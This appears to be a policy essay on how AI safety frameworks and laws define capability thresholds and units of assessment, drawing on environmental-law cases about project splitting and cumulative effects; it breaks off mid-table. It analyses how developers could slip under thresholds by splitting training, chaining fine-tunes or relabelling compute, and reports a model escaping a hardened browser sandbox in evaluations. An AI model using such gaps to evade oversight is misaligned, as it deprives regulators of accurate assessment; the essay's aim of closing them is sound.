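Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the known-weapons threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

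"Significantly help" uses the same adverb as NEPA but without the ten factors for judging significance. It could mean saving someone a week, doubling their chance of success, or turning certain failure into possible success. The sentence also has no baseline, so an assessor who compares the model with a search engine will find much more help than one who compares it with last year's free chatbots.

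Anthropic's example of a "basic technical background" is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This covers both a biologist with three years of laboratory practice and a programmer who has never worked in a laboratory. A group of ten such graduates is also far more capable than one alone, and Anthropic does not state how much money or time to assume they have. Read literally, "create/obtain and deploy" leaves a model below the threshold if it helps a great deal with making a weapon but hardly at all with releasing it.

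The outcome may be the least settled part of the wording. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers legal definitions in separate documents. California's SB 53 defines the term by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people and injured thousands, would probably count as catastrophic under California's definition, but it fell far short of destabilising global systems. An assessor who applied Anthropic's plain sense strictly could exclude most chemical weapons from a threshold that names them.

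For now this vagueness probably does little harm, because Anthropic already applies the protections the threshold calls for and promises to maintain or improve them. It would matter more if the company wanted to argue that a new model fell below the threshold.

Anthropic drafted the novel-weapons threshold more carefully. A model meets the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic restates this as a scenario in which a well-resourced team uses the model to design and deploy an agent from start to finish, work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

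Footnotes give figures or examples for four of the phrases. Catastrophic harm means consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The small number of specialists means "hundreds".

This is an improvement because it replaces a matter of degree with the question of whether the team still needs the specialist. The 2023 baseline also stops the threshold from rising each time a better chatbot becomes ordinary. But $2 million and $90 million both count as "millions", and 200 and 900 are both "hundreds". Anthropic offers most of these figures only as examples. "Could" has no probability attached, so one assessor may require the team to succeed usually, while another may accept one success in fifty.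 And if the main barrier turns out to be materials or practical laboratory skill, a model could replace the specialist, as the scenario describes, without removing the main barrier mentioned in the opening sentence.

Nobody can test the scenario directly, because that would mean asking a team to build a pandemic weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It relies instead on written arguments for safety, and acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. Its policy is more exact about automated AI research, where one test is whether the rate of progress doubles.

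### The same danger in other developers' words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the danger similarly, setting a "High" threshold for help with known threats and a "Critical" one for novel threats. Google DeepMind's third framework, from September 2025, has a single level for this kind of danger.

| | Anthropic, known weapons | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
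| Actor | People with basic technical backgrounds | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Uplift in reference scenarios |
| Baseline | None given | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | None given |
| Outcome | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon with catastrophic potential | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

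The word "relevant" in OpenAI's version probably excludes the programmer whom Anthropic's version includes. A model can also meet OpenAI's threshold by helping to create the threat, even if it gives no help with releasing it. The threshold's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so assessors should count everything chatbots have added since. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, points out that OpenAI doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that is the difference between 100 potential weapon-makers and a million.

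Google DeepMind's "expected harm" combines probability and severity, which brings its threshold closest to a true risk threshold. But the company does not state how much harm is "severe", so an assessor who calculates expected harm has no figure to compare it with.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for novel weapons differ more than they seem to. OpenAI's Critical threshold applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's applies if a model can stand in for an expert the team lacks. A model that made top specialists more productive but couldn't replace them might cross only OpenAI's threshold. A model that replaced the specialist for a team of recent PhDs would cross Anthropic's, and also OpenAI's if a recent PhD counts as "an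 expert".

OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. The newer document repeats the High and Critical wording for biological and chemical threats almost unchanged, as Tiers 2 and 3, and adds examples for each tier. Examples are an easy way to get assessors to agree, but these overlap. Troubleshooting common failures is an example of Tier 1, while accurate and successful troubleshooting belongs to Tier 2. The two documents also use different scales of harm. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The later document's definition includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

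### A cyber threshold meets a real model

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for hacking to a model called Astra. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

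On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on a benchmark for writing exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra had already seen the answers, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra discovered and used two zero-days. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

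A literal-minded assessor could still object that a browser and an operating system may not be "many" systems, and that the announcement does not go through the severity levels. OpenAI's summary of the threshold is also looser than the original. It changes many critical systems to "many well-protected systems", and no human intervention to no "person guiding each step". OpenAI used this flexibility to reach the more cautious answer, and was probably right to, but a company in a hurry could use it to reach the opposite one.

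OpenAI's lower cyber threshold is even vaguer. It refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and "operationally relevant" flaws. The 2025 version doesn't specify who receives the help, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* specifies "small organizations". In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

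### How quantitative the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale for each criterion runs from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (an exemplary commitment). Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed every score for consistency.

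Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. On qualitative thresholds, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did best with 50 percent each, while Google DeepMind got 25 percent. Quantitative thresholds were much rarer, and 8 of the 12 developers scored 10 percent or less on them. The typical fault was using a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much is meaningful. OpenAI earned some credit for its threshold on AI self-improvement, which is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. No developer expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

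The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues measured whether a commitment was present, so a precise threshold set far too high would still score well. They also assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which predates the footnotes about COVID-19 and recent PhDs. Their employer, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. These limits cast little doubt on the finding about numbers, since a reader can check whether a threshold contains one.

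Developers have an understandable reason to avoid numbers, because a number can embarrass the company that publishes it. Numbers are useful to outsiders for the same reason. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose cyber results exceeded those thresholds, and in August it removed them from the final version. OpenAI sets performance levels in advance for some of its tests, as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* does not give the figures. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

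### Rewriting a vague threshold

Anthropic's known-weapons threshold illustrates what more exact wording would need. The figures below are invented. A real drafter would have to justify theirs with a published risk model, much as a Californian agency must support its tonnage threshold.

> A model crosses this threshold if it helps people with a science degree but no laboratory training to make and release a known chemical or biological agent that could kill more than 1,000 people. Helping means raising their success rate by at least 10 percentage points over that of similar people who have the internet and the AI models anyone could download at the end of 2023. Testers measure this in a randomised trial where each person works alone for eight weeks with $5,000. Outside specialists choose harmless tasks that stand in for the hardest steps. Testers switch off the model's safeguards and provide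 any tools a real user could add. The model counts as over the threshold unless the upper end of the 90 percent confidence interval for the increase is below 10 points.

The actor, the help, the baseline, the outcome and the test are now all explicit. Downloadable models make a practical baseline because testers can still run them years later, whereas companies retire their closed models.

The final sentence of the rule determines how a model is classified when the evidence is weak. Suppose 10 percent of the comparison group succeed, and 14 percent of the group with the model. With 100 people in each group, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the upper end is 11.5 and the model counts as over the threshold. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper end falls to about 9.3 and the model is below the threshold. A developer that believes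 its model is safe therefore has a reason to pay for a larger trial.

Such a trial would cost $2 million before wages, at $5,000 for each of 400 people. A developer could not repeat it for every release and would need cheaper tests to decide when it was worthwhile. The trial would also give a precise but wrong result if the harmless tasks were poor stand-ins for the dangerous ones.

A precise rule also misses dangers its drafter did not foresee, such as a model that is useless to a lone graduate but very helpful to a group of engineers. In California, a numeric threshold normally settles the question, but agencies must still consider evidence that a project below it has a significant effect. The AI rule could similarly count a model as over the threshold if other evidence shows that it gives comparable help towards the same outcome. Assessors would sometimes disagree about whether the help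 is comparable, but they would have an explicit standard for judging it.

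## Defining the unit of assessment so that splitting a project does not escape it

A precisely worded threshold is still easy to avoid if the developer can choose what the assessor measures. Suppose a law requires a full study for any quarry larger than 50 hectares. A company that wants 120 hectares can apply for three adjoining quarries of 40 hectares each, and every application will truthfully describe a quarry below the limit. Environmental lawyers call dividing a project this way segmentation. It can happen without bad intent, because large works usually go ahead in stages and an official who sees one stage at a time may never add them up.

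### Tests for what belongs together

The Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations required US agencies to review "connected actions" together. Two actions were connected if one triggered the other, if one could not proceed without the other, or if both were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them. The D.C. Circuit applied this rule in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014). The council has since withdrawn the rule with the rest of its regulations, so challengers can no longer cite it as binding law, though drafters can still borrow its wording.

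Road projects needed a more specific rule because a road network has no natural edges. The Federal Highway Administration requires the stretch under review to connect logical end points and to be long enough for a broad look at its effects. The stretch must also have independent utility, meaning that it would be usable and worth its cost even if no other road were built in the area. Finally, it must not restrict the alternatives for foreseeable later improvements. A bypass that ends in a field until the next stage is built would lack both a logical end point and independent utility.

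The D.C. Circuit considered the limits of this approach in two 1987 cases. In one, planners had abandoned a large subway scheme for a shorter line, and the court let them assess the shorter line alone because it made sense without the rest. The other was about widening 16 miles of Interstate 270 outside Washington. The challengers wanted the review to continue to the Beltway, but 45 percent of the traffic neither started nor ended there, so the Beltway was no more logical an end point than the junction the planners had chosen. The court added that every part of a highway network helps traffic on the other parts. If mutual benefit were enough to join projects, no road could count as a separate project. Mutual benefit is also too broad a test for an AI developer's models, since nearly all of them share code, data and staff.

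### A road and the timber at the end of it

In the early 1980s the Forest Service wanted to build a gravel road into the Jersey Jack area, a roadless part of the Nezperce National Forest in Idaho, so that loggers could reach timber it planned to sell. It assessed the road alone and found no significant impact. It then assessed the timber sales one at a time, with the same result. None of the assessments considered the combined effects of the sales, either with one another or with the road.

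Ranchers, outfitters and conservation groups sued. The trial judge treated the case as only a decision to build a forest road, and thought a joint study would require "needless speculation" about the timber sales. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Ninth Circuit reversed and required one impact statement for the road and the sales together. Loggers needed the road to get the timber out, and the Forest Service would not have built it without the sales, so it is hard to call the sales speculative. According to a summary of the case, also titled *Thomas v. Peterson*, the agency's correspondence confirmed the connection. A regional official had written that sales in the immediate future depended on early completion of parts of the road.

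The order of the reviews mattered too. Once the government has paid for a road, each later timber sale looks cheaper than it would have at the start, so a study of the sales alone comes too late to influence the main choice. Hapke's article on the ruling, *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), examined it as the first appellate decision to interpret the connected-action regulations.

This case was fairly easy to decide because the dependence ran both ways. One-way dependence doesn't necessarily make two things a single project, as when a new hotel depends on an existing motorway.

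### Four applications for one pipeline

Tennessee Gas owned a 1950s pipeline that carried gas from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey. Between 2010 and 2013 it laid a second, wider pipe beside the old one along the whole eastern section. The company applied for this work as four projects. The first covered about 130 miles and left seven gaps. The other three, which were roughly 7, 40 and 8 miles long, filled those gaps.

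The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reviewed the 40-mile project by itself and found no significant impact. During the review, crews were building or had just finished the first project, and for part of that time the commission also had applications pending for the other two. Delaware Riverkeeper Network, an environmental group, calculated that the 40-mile project cleared 265 acres of forest and that all four projects together permanently deforested 628 acres.

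The commission argued that each project added capacity under separate contracts with gas shippers. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because gas entered the eastern section at one end and passed through every new piece of pipe before leaving at the other, so no customer used the 40-mile project alone. The projects were also financially connected, since Tennessee Gas had calculated its prices from the combined costs of the first and third, and acknowledged that the first had made the third cheap. The first project needed 130 miles of pipe to add 350,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is about 1,000 cubic feet of gas), while the third needed only 40 miles to add 636,000, about six times as much per mile.

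The commission's only argument about end points was that no stopping place was more logical than another. The judges replied that this reasoning would let the commission approve a pipeline in one-foot sections.

Tennessee Gas also said it had not known at the start that it would replace the whole line. The court accepted that this might be true but still ruled against the commission, because by the third review the commission could see how the projects were connected. A rule that doesn't require proof of motive is much easier to enforce, since an outsider can compare maps and dates but can rarely show what a company intended.

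The weakness of this ruling is that it depended so much on timing. The judges wrote that if the first project had been in service for a decade, the later ones could have had a purpose of their own. The court later called the overlap in time the "critical" factor, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. A company that finishes each stage before applying for the next therefore has a better defence, even if the finished pipeline is identical. The Supreme Court's 2025 Seven County ruling has since given agencies more freedom to decide where a project ends.

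### The empty floors at Laurel Heights

California's leading case concerns a project whose later stage had not yet begun. In 1985 the University of California bought a 354,000-square-foot building in Laurel Heights, San Francisco. The state transport department held a lease on half of it until 1990, with an option to stay until 1995, so the university could use only about 100,000 square feet at first. Its environmental report covered the move of pharmacy researchers into that space. Neighbours worried about toxic chemicals and radioactive materials objected that the report left out the other 254,000 square feet.

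The university replied that it had not formally approved any use for the rest. In *Laurel Heights Improvement Assn. v. Regents of University of California* (1988), the Supreme Court of California held that this reversed the proper order, because a report is meant to inform the approval. Under the court's two-part test, a report must cover a future expansion if the expansion is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the first project and will probably change that project's scope, nature or environmental effects.

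Both parts were easy to satisfy. The university itself had estimated that the number of people in the building would rise from 460 to 860. Its chancellor had written that at least 80 percent of the building would eventually go to academic units working mainly on biomedical research. The university argued that such letters were not official decisions, but the court considered what the evidence showed, regardless of who had signed it.

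The test does not cover a plan that is only "a gleam in a planner's eye," and the agency may postpone studying an expansion while nobody can yet say whether it will happen. The Supreme Court of California also let the research already under way continue while the university wrote a new report.

This is probably the US test that transfers best to AI, because developers order chips and plan training runs well in advance and leave the same sort of paper trail. A regulator with access to those plans could require the first assessment to cover the later stages the company already expects. Without access, the regulator would have to rely on public announcements.

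### Irish bogs and Madrid's ring road

European judges have put less weight on how a project's parts depend on one another and more on their combined effect. The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999) concerned Irish limits below which certain projects needed no assessment. According to edie, an environmental news service, the limits applied to intensive farming on uncultivated or semi-natural land, new forestry and land reclamation, and peat extraction, for which the limit was 50 hectares. The Court rejected limits based on size alone, as it later did in the Vienna hotel case, and held that a member state could not let developers defeat the directive by splitting projects. A limit that ignored combined effects could allow every project of a given type to escape assessment, even where the projects were significant together.

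Ireland did not dispute that peat projects had never undergone an impact assessment, even though machines had made small-scale cutting much more intensive. The limit was therefore exempting a whole industry from assessment, but this evidence doesn't show how many bog owners had divided their land on purpose.

Ireland reduced its limits for forestry and peat in 2001, according to a legal summary from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. But the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026) reports that the European Commission is taking the country back to court because significant cutting continues without planning permission or assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares. This time the complaint is largely about enforcement, which a better definition of the project cannot fix. The Commission says local authorities are not acting on evidence of illegal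 cutting.

In the Madrid case (C-142/07, decided in 2008), the city was rebuilding its M-30 ring road, with long new tunnels, as a series of separate projects. A Spanish environmental group challenged the lack of a full assessment. The Court repeated that splitting could not defeat the directive and told the Spanish court to consider whether the projects belonged together, based on how close and similar they were and how they interacted. It also held that improving a road can count as building one if the work is equivalent in size and manner. The directive listed the construction of certain roads, and a narrower reading would have let a city rebuild a motorway without assessment by calling the work maintenance. Software developers face a similar question about whether an update counts as a new model when it involves about as much work as one.

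### Stopping just below the limit

A developer can also avoid a threshold by building something a little smaller than it otherwise would. When many developers do this, projects bunch just below the threshold, and few fall just above it.

Under the Planning Act 2008, a solar farm in England above 50 megawatts needed consent from a government minister, while a smaller one needed only ordinary planning permission, usually from the local council. Proposals for 49.9-megawatt farms became common. In 2024 the government concluded that the limit was distorting the market, because panels had improved so much since 2008 that an ordinary mid-sized farm now exceeded it. The government raised the limit to 100 megawatts from the end of 2025.

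Planning law may not explain the whole cluster. The rules for connecting to the electricity grid in England and Wales also change at 50 megawatts, and a generator below that size can usually operate without a licence. Some sites may have had enough land or grid capacity for only about 50 megawatts. The 2025 change can help separate these explanations. The grid rules still have a threshold at 50 megawatts, so if new proposals at 49.9 become rare, planning law was probably the main cause. A new cluster at 99.9 would be harder to interpret, because the grid rules have another threshold at 100.

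Since early 2024, national policy has measured a solar farm's megawatts by the capacity of its inverters, the equipment that converts the panels' output for the grid. A farm with 70 megawatts of panels and 49.9 megawatts of inverters was therefore below the old limit. Its owner could add panels and cover more land without changing who reviewed the farm.

Economists have measured bunching more carefully among French companies, which take on many legal duties when they reach 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50 employees in data from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. But Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*,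 compared the headcounts that firms reported with payroll records and found that the drop largely disappeared in the payroll records. Many firms had apparently reported 49 employees while employing more.

This kind of test would be of little use for AI. Few developers train models near 10^26 operations, and most do not publish how many they used, so nobody could tell whether a cluster at 9.9 × 10^25 was due to chance.

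### What counts as one model

The unit of assessment is harder to define for an AI model than for a quarry, which has a boundary on a map. A developer typically trains a base model, trains it further, releases several versions, makes smaller copies and keeps some versions for its own staff. It may sell different sets of weights under one name, or almost the same weights under different names.

California's SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot avoid the law in the most obvious way, by splitting a model's training into stages. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies, although neither stage would reach the threshold by itself.

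The statute is weaker when two companies share the work. It defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person training the model has used or intends to use. If one company did the first stage above and sold the result to another, which did the second, neither would be a frontier developer on a literal reading. The definition sensibly spares a small firm that downloads a huge model and adjusts it slightly. But SB 53 has no language that counts affiliates' compute, as it does for their revenue. A court might well refuse to treat two sister companies as unrelated, though a drafter could remove the doubt with one sentence.

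*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the vetoed SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The EU uses a proportion instead. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company cannot determine the original figure for a model that poses systemic risk, it uses a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Work that the original developer does after the main training run belongs to the same model, so the developer cannot restart the count with each update.

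A chain of outside companies could still stay below the one-third threshold. Suppose the original model needed 3 × 10^25 operations and three companies in turn each add 9 × 10^24, or 30 percent. Each stays below the threshold, but together they add 90 percent of the original computation. Counting all modifications since the last version that a provider took responsibility for would fix this. Each company would then need to know how much computation the previous ones had used, which is a lot to expect with models that anyone can download.

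Distillation is harder to fit into any compute rule. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. As an invented example, suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, and a student with 40 billion parameters trains on them once. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token and training about six:

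(2 × 4 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12) + (6 × 4 × 10^10 × 5 × 10^12) = 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

A recital in the EU AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic data toward the total, and that computation makes up most of this figure. Even so, the student model reaches only about half of the EU threshold, however much computation was used to train the teacher model.

Adding the teacher's training to the student's total would be too broad, because every small distilled model would then count as a frontier model. It would also stretch the reasoning in *Thomas v. Peterson*, since the developer would have built the teacher anyway, even though the student could not exist without it. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. It would probably be better to require developers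 to run the teacher's capability tests on any student that may have inherited a dangerous ability, whatever the student cost.

SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a model, but it defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. A developer therefore does not have to publish one for a model that only its staff use. Large developers must still cover internal use in their safety frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of its risks.

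Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a narrower trigger for internal models than for public releases. The company promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. The trigger for public releases also covers chemical and biological weapons. Leaving these weapons out of the internal trigger makes sense if only trusted employees can use the model, but less sense if someone steals it. The 30 days start only when the company makes its determination, so a slow determination postpones the deadline.

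### Five small releases

For public releases, Anthropic promises an analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than all models whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, but its policy gives no figure for "significantly". Suppose another developer adopted the same idea, set the trigger at a 20 percent gain on a capability score, and then released five models, each scoring 15 percent higher than the last.

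| Release | Score (starting model = 100) | Gain over previous release | Gain over last fully assessed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 115 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 132 | 15% | 32%: full assessment |
| 3 | 152 | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 175 | 15% | 32%: full assessment |
| 5 | 201 | 15% | 15% |

A rule might require a full assessment when a model scores at least 20 percent higher than a reference model. If a developer makes five releases, each scoring 15 percent higher than the one before, and compares each only with its predecessor, none triggers an assessment, although the score has doubled (1.15^5 = 2.01). With steps of 19 percent, the score would double in four releases. If the developer compares each model with the last one that had a full assessment, the second and fourth releases both cross the threshold. The reference model has to stay fixed until another model has had a full assessment,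 so that no release can score 20 percent or more above the last assessed model without being assessed itself.

Anthropic's wording could either catch or miss a large gain split across small releases. Its reference is every model with a public analysis of the relevant risks, and it accepts a system card, the report that usually accompanies a release, as such an analysis. If small releases came with no risk analysis, the reference would stay the same and the gains would add up, but if each came with a short system card that touched on the risks, the reference would move up every time and a full comparison might never be required. A drafter can close this gap by specifying that only a full assessment resets the reference.

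Anthropic's regular reporting limits the damage. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models, whether or not any of them was a significant advance. It expects to analyse similar models as a group and to justify the grouping. Grouping them is a reasonable way to save effort, and it also brings small steps together in one document, as the court wanted for the pipeline.

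The choice between a moving and a fixed reference also comes up in proposals to slow AI development. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a lag, where a company may use only models above a certain age for AI research, from a freeze, where it may not use any model above a chosen capability level. If capability doubled every year, a six-month lag would always permit models with up to about 71 percent of the latest capability, so the permitted level would also double every year, while under a freeze it would stay the same.

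A percentage trigger also needs a suitable scale. If a model scores 85 on a test with a maximum of 100, a successor can improve on that score by at most 18 percent, so it could not reach a 20 percent trigger. The developer would need to use an open-ended measure, such as the length of task a model can complete, or measure the fall in errors instead.

### Relabelling

There seems to be no public record of an AI developer using the gaps described above, either by dividing a training run or by passing a model between companies, to stay below a legal threshold. But whether a safety document appears on time can depend on how the developer labels the model. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as "experimental" and published its model card, a summary of tests and limits, several weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not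 a frontier model. Neither case proves evasion, and OpenAI had a fair argument, since GPT-4.1 was not more capable than the reasoning models it had already assessed. But both companies applied the labels themselves, and no outsider had the authority to overrule them.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, November 2026) proposes limiting the computing power that AI companies use to make models more capable. A company under such a limit would have a strong incentive to describe its research as safety work or product development. The definition therefore has to work even if companies "adjust or reframe their activities", and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it.

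Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet both requirements, but Westover and Sheffield reject this because they want companies to be free to spend the rest of their computing power on safety research and serving customers. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress. They also largely ignore activities that use little computation. They would consider dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if these proved too hard to police. A court makes much the same choice when it is doubtful whether stages form one project and it must decide whether to treat them as one.

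The burden would fall on safety research that also makes models more useful, as much of it does. A companion proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), counts any work that improves capabilities toward a company's limit, even if it also improves safety. A company close to its limit might then cut the safety project first. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to write, and that companies could misclassify work without anyone lying.

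Their unit of assessment is harder to escape by splitting than a model or a project, because the limit applies to a share of all the company's computing power. Dividing a training run into ten jobs leaves the total unchanged. To check the labels, the company would log every workload and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe around 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with odds proportional to the computation they used, and a third-party auditor would verify the disclosure.

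Drawing in proportion to computation has a useful consequence. Suppose a company has mislabelled 5 percent of the computation in the exempt categories. The chance that at least one of 30 independent draws lands on it is

1 − 0.95^30 = 0.79.

The chance of selection is the same whether the 5 percent is one large project or 50 small ones, so splitting the work does not help hide it from the draw. Splitting may still help hide what the work is for, because an auditor who draws one of the 50 small jobs might see only routine data filtering. Dean and Larsen therefore also want the logs to link each research job to the other jobs and AI agents it started.

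## Choosing the baseline and counting effects that accumulate

Treating one developer's small steps as a single project does not address harm that many developers cause together. A factory may truthfully report that it adds only a little to a river's pollution, and so may each of the twenty factories upstream. The apparent size of a contribution depends on the baseline, which is the state of the world an assessor compares the project with. It also matters whether anyone adds up the contributions.

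### One more jail in lower Manhattan

The Second Circuit's *Hanly v. Kleindienst* (1972) concerned a federal jail for about 449 people next to Chinatown in New York. The agency building the jail first explained in a short memorandum why the project needed no impact statement. After the court found the memorandum not detailed enough, the agency wrote a 25-page assessment and reached the same conclusion.

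The judges told agencies to consider two factors when deciding whether an effect is significant. The first is how far the harm exceeds that of existing uses in the area. A new highway usually does less harm among other highways than in a roadless park. The second is the absolute amount of harm, including what it adds to conditions that are already bad. One more factory in an industrial zone could push the accumulated damage past what the environment can withstand.

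In a heavily polluted area the two questions can have opposite answers, because a project may be typical of the neighbourhood and still add more pollution than it can bear. An agency that asked only the first question would keep sending jails and factories to places that already have them. The judges acknowledged that a jail might have an adverse impact at Park Avenue and 72nd Street, where zoning did not allow one.

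A city jail with about 1,200 prisoners already stood within two or three blocks of the nearest apartments, so the majority saw little sign of a significant effect. The judges still sent the case back because the agency had not determined whether the new jail would increase crime and had given residents no chance to submit evidence.

Chief Judge Friendly dissented. He observed that "significant" can mean anything from "not trivial" to "momentous", and he placed NEPA's meaning near the lower end. He thought an agency should write a full statement whenever a harmful effect is fairly arguable, since the statement exists to inform the agency before it commits money. He also feared that if preliminary assessments became too elaborate, agencies would use them to replace full statements in the doubtful cases. This agency now faced a third assessment to show that it did not need a statement, and he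 thought it should write one instead. The majority replied that "arguably significant" was as vague as "significant".

Friendly disagreed about the baseline too. About 3,000 people lived in two apartment complexes that would face the new jail from 100 to 150 feet away, and they could barely see the old one, if at all. The old jail was therefore a poor baseline for judging how the new one would affect them. Similarly, a dangerous AI model that only a few vetted laboratories can use is a poor baseline for one that anyone can download.

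### Coal mines and aircraft noise

In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted a single impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains, in parts of four states. The federal government owned or controlled 60 to 80 percent of the coal there and approved leases and mining plans separately. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government did not have to write a regional statement, because nobody had proposed a regional plan. Without a plan, officials could not predict how much mining there would be.

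The groups did win a narrower point, which is that an agency must consider the consequences of several pending proposals together when they will have cumulative effects on a region. This requirement does not cover projects that companies are only contemplating, and courts will usually accept the agency's choice of region.

Environmental Law Reporter's *NEPA Off the Top* (1976) objected that this let the government merely react to whatever companies proposed. A regional study could have compared sites and allowed mining first where the land would recover most easily, an option that a study of one mine would not reveal. The article also quoted the Senate report on NEPA, which complained of important decisions made in "small but steady increments".

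AI frameworks lack even the limited duty in *Kleppe*, because each developer assesses only its own models. The European Commission is probably best placed to compare several companies' models, since every developer above the EU's compute threshold must notify it.

Another approach is to consider combined effects in every individual study. In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Higginson* (1981), the Interior Department had delayed and then abandoned a joint study of federal water projects in the Colorado River Basin. The D.C. Circuit let environmental groups challenge the change of policy. It also noted that all parties agreed that, even without a joint study, the department's impact statements had to evaluate the projects' cumulative effects.

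The 1978 regulations, since withdrawn, put this duty into a general definition. They defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action added to other "past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever took them. Individually minor actions still counted if they were "collectively significant" over time. Unlike the tests for segmentation, this definition did not require the actions to depend on one another or to have the same owner. The reason for the rule, according to EPA (1999) in guidance for its reviewers, is that effects too small to matter separately can build up from several sources and degrade important resources.

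The definition decided the D.C. Circuit's *Grand Canyon Trust v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2002). St. George, a growing city in Utah, wanted to replace its airport with a larger one about 25 miles from Zion National Park. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found no significant impact, reasoning that traffic at the old airport would have grown anyway. It counted flights on established routes over or near the park. At the time of the study, St. George accounted for 31 flights a day, and about 250 others had no connection with the city. For 2008, the FAA predicted 48 a day from the old airport or 54 from the new one. The predicted increase was therefore 6 flights a day if the baseline is the old airport's 2008 traffic, but 23 if it is the traffic at the time of the study.

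| Baseline | Daily flights above the baseline in 2008 |
| --- | --- |
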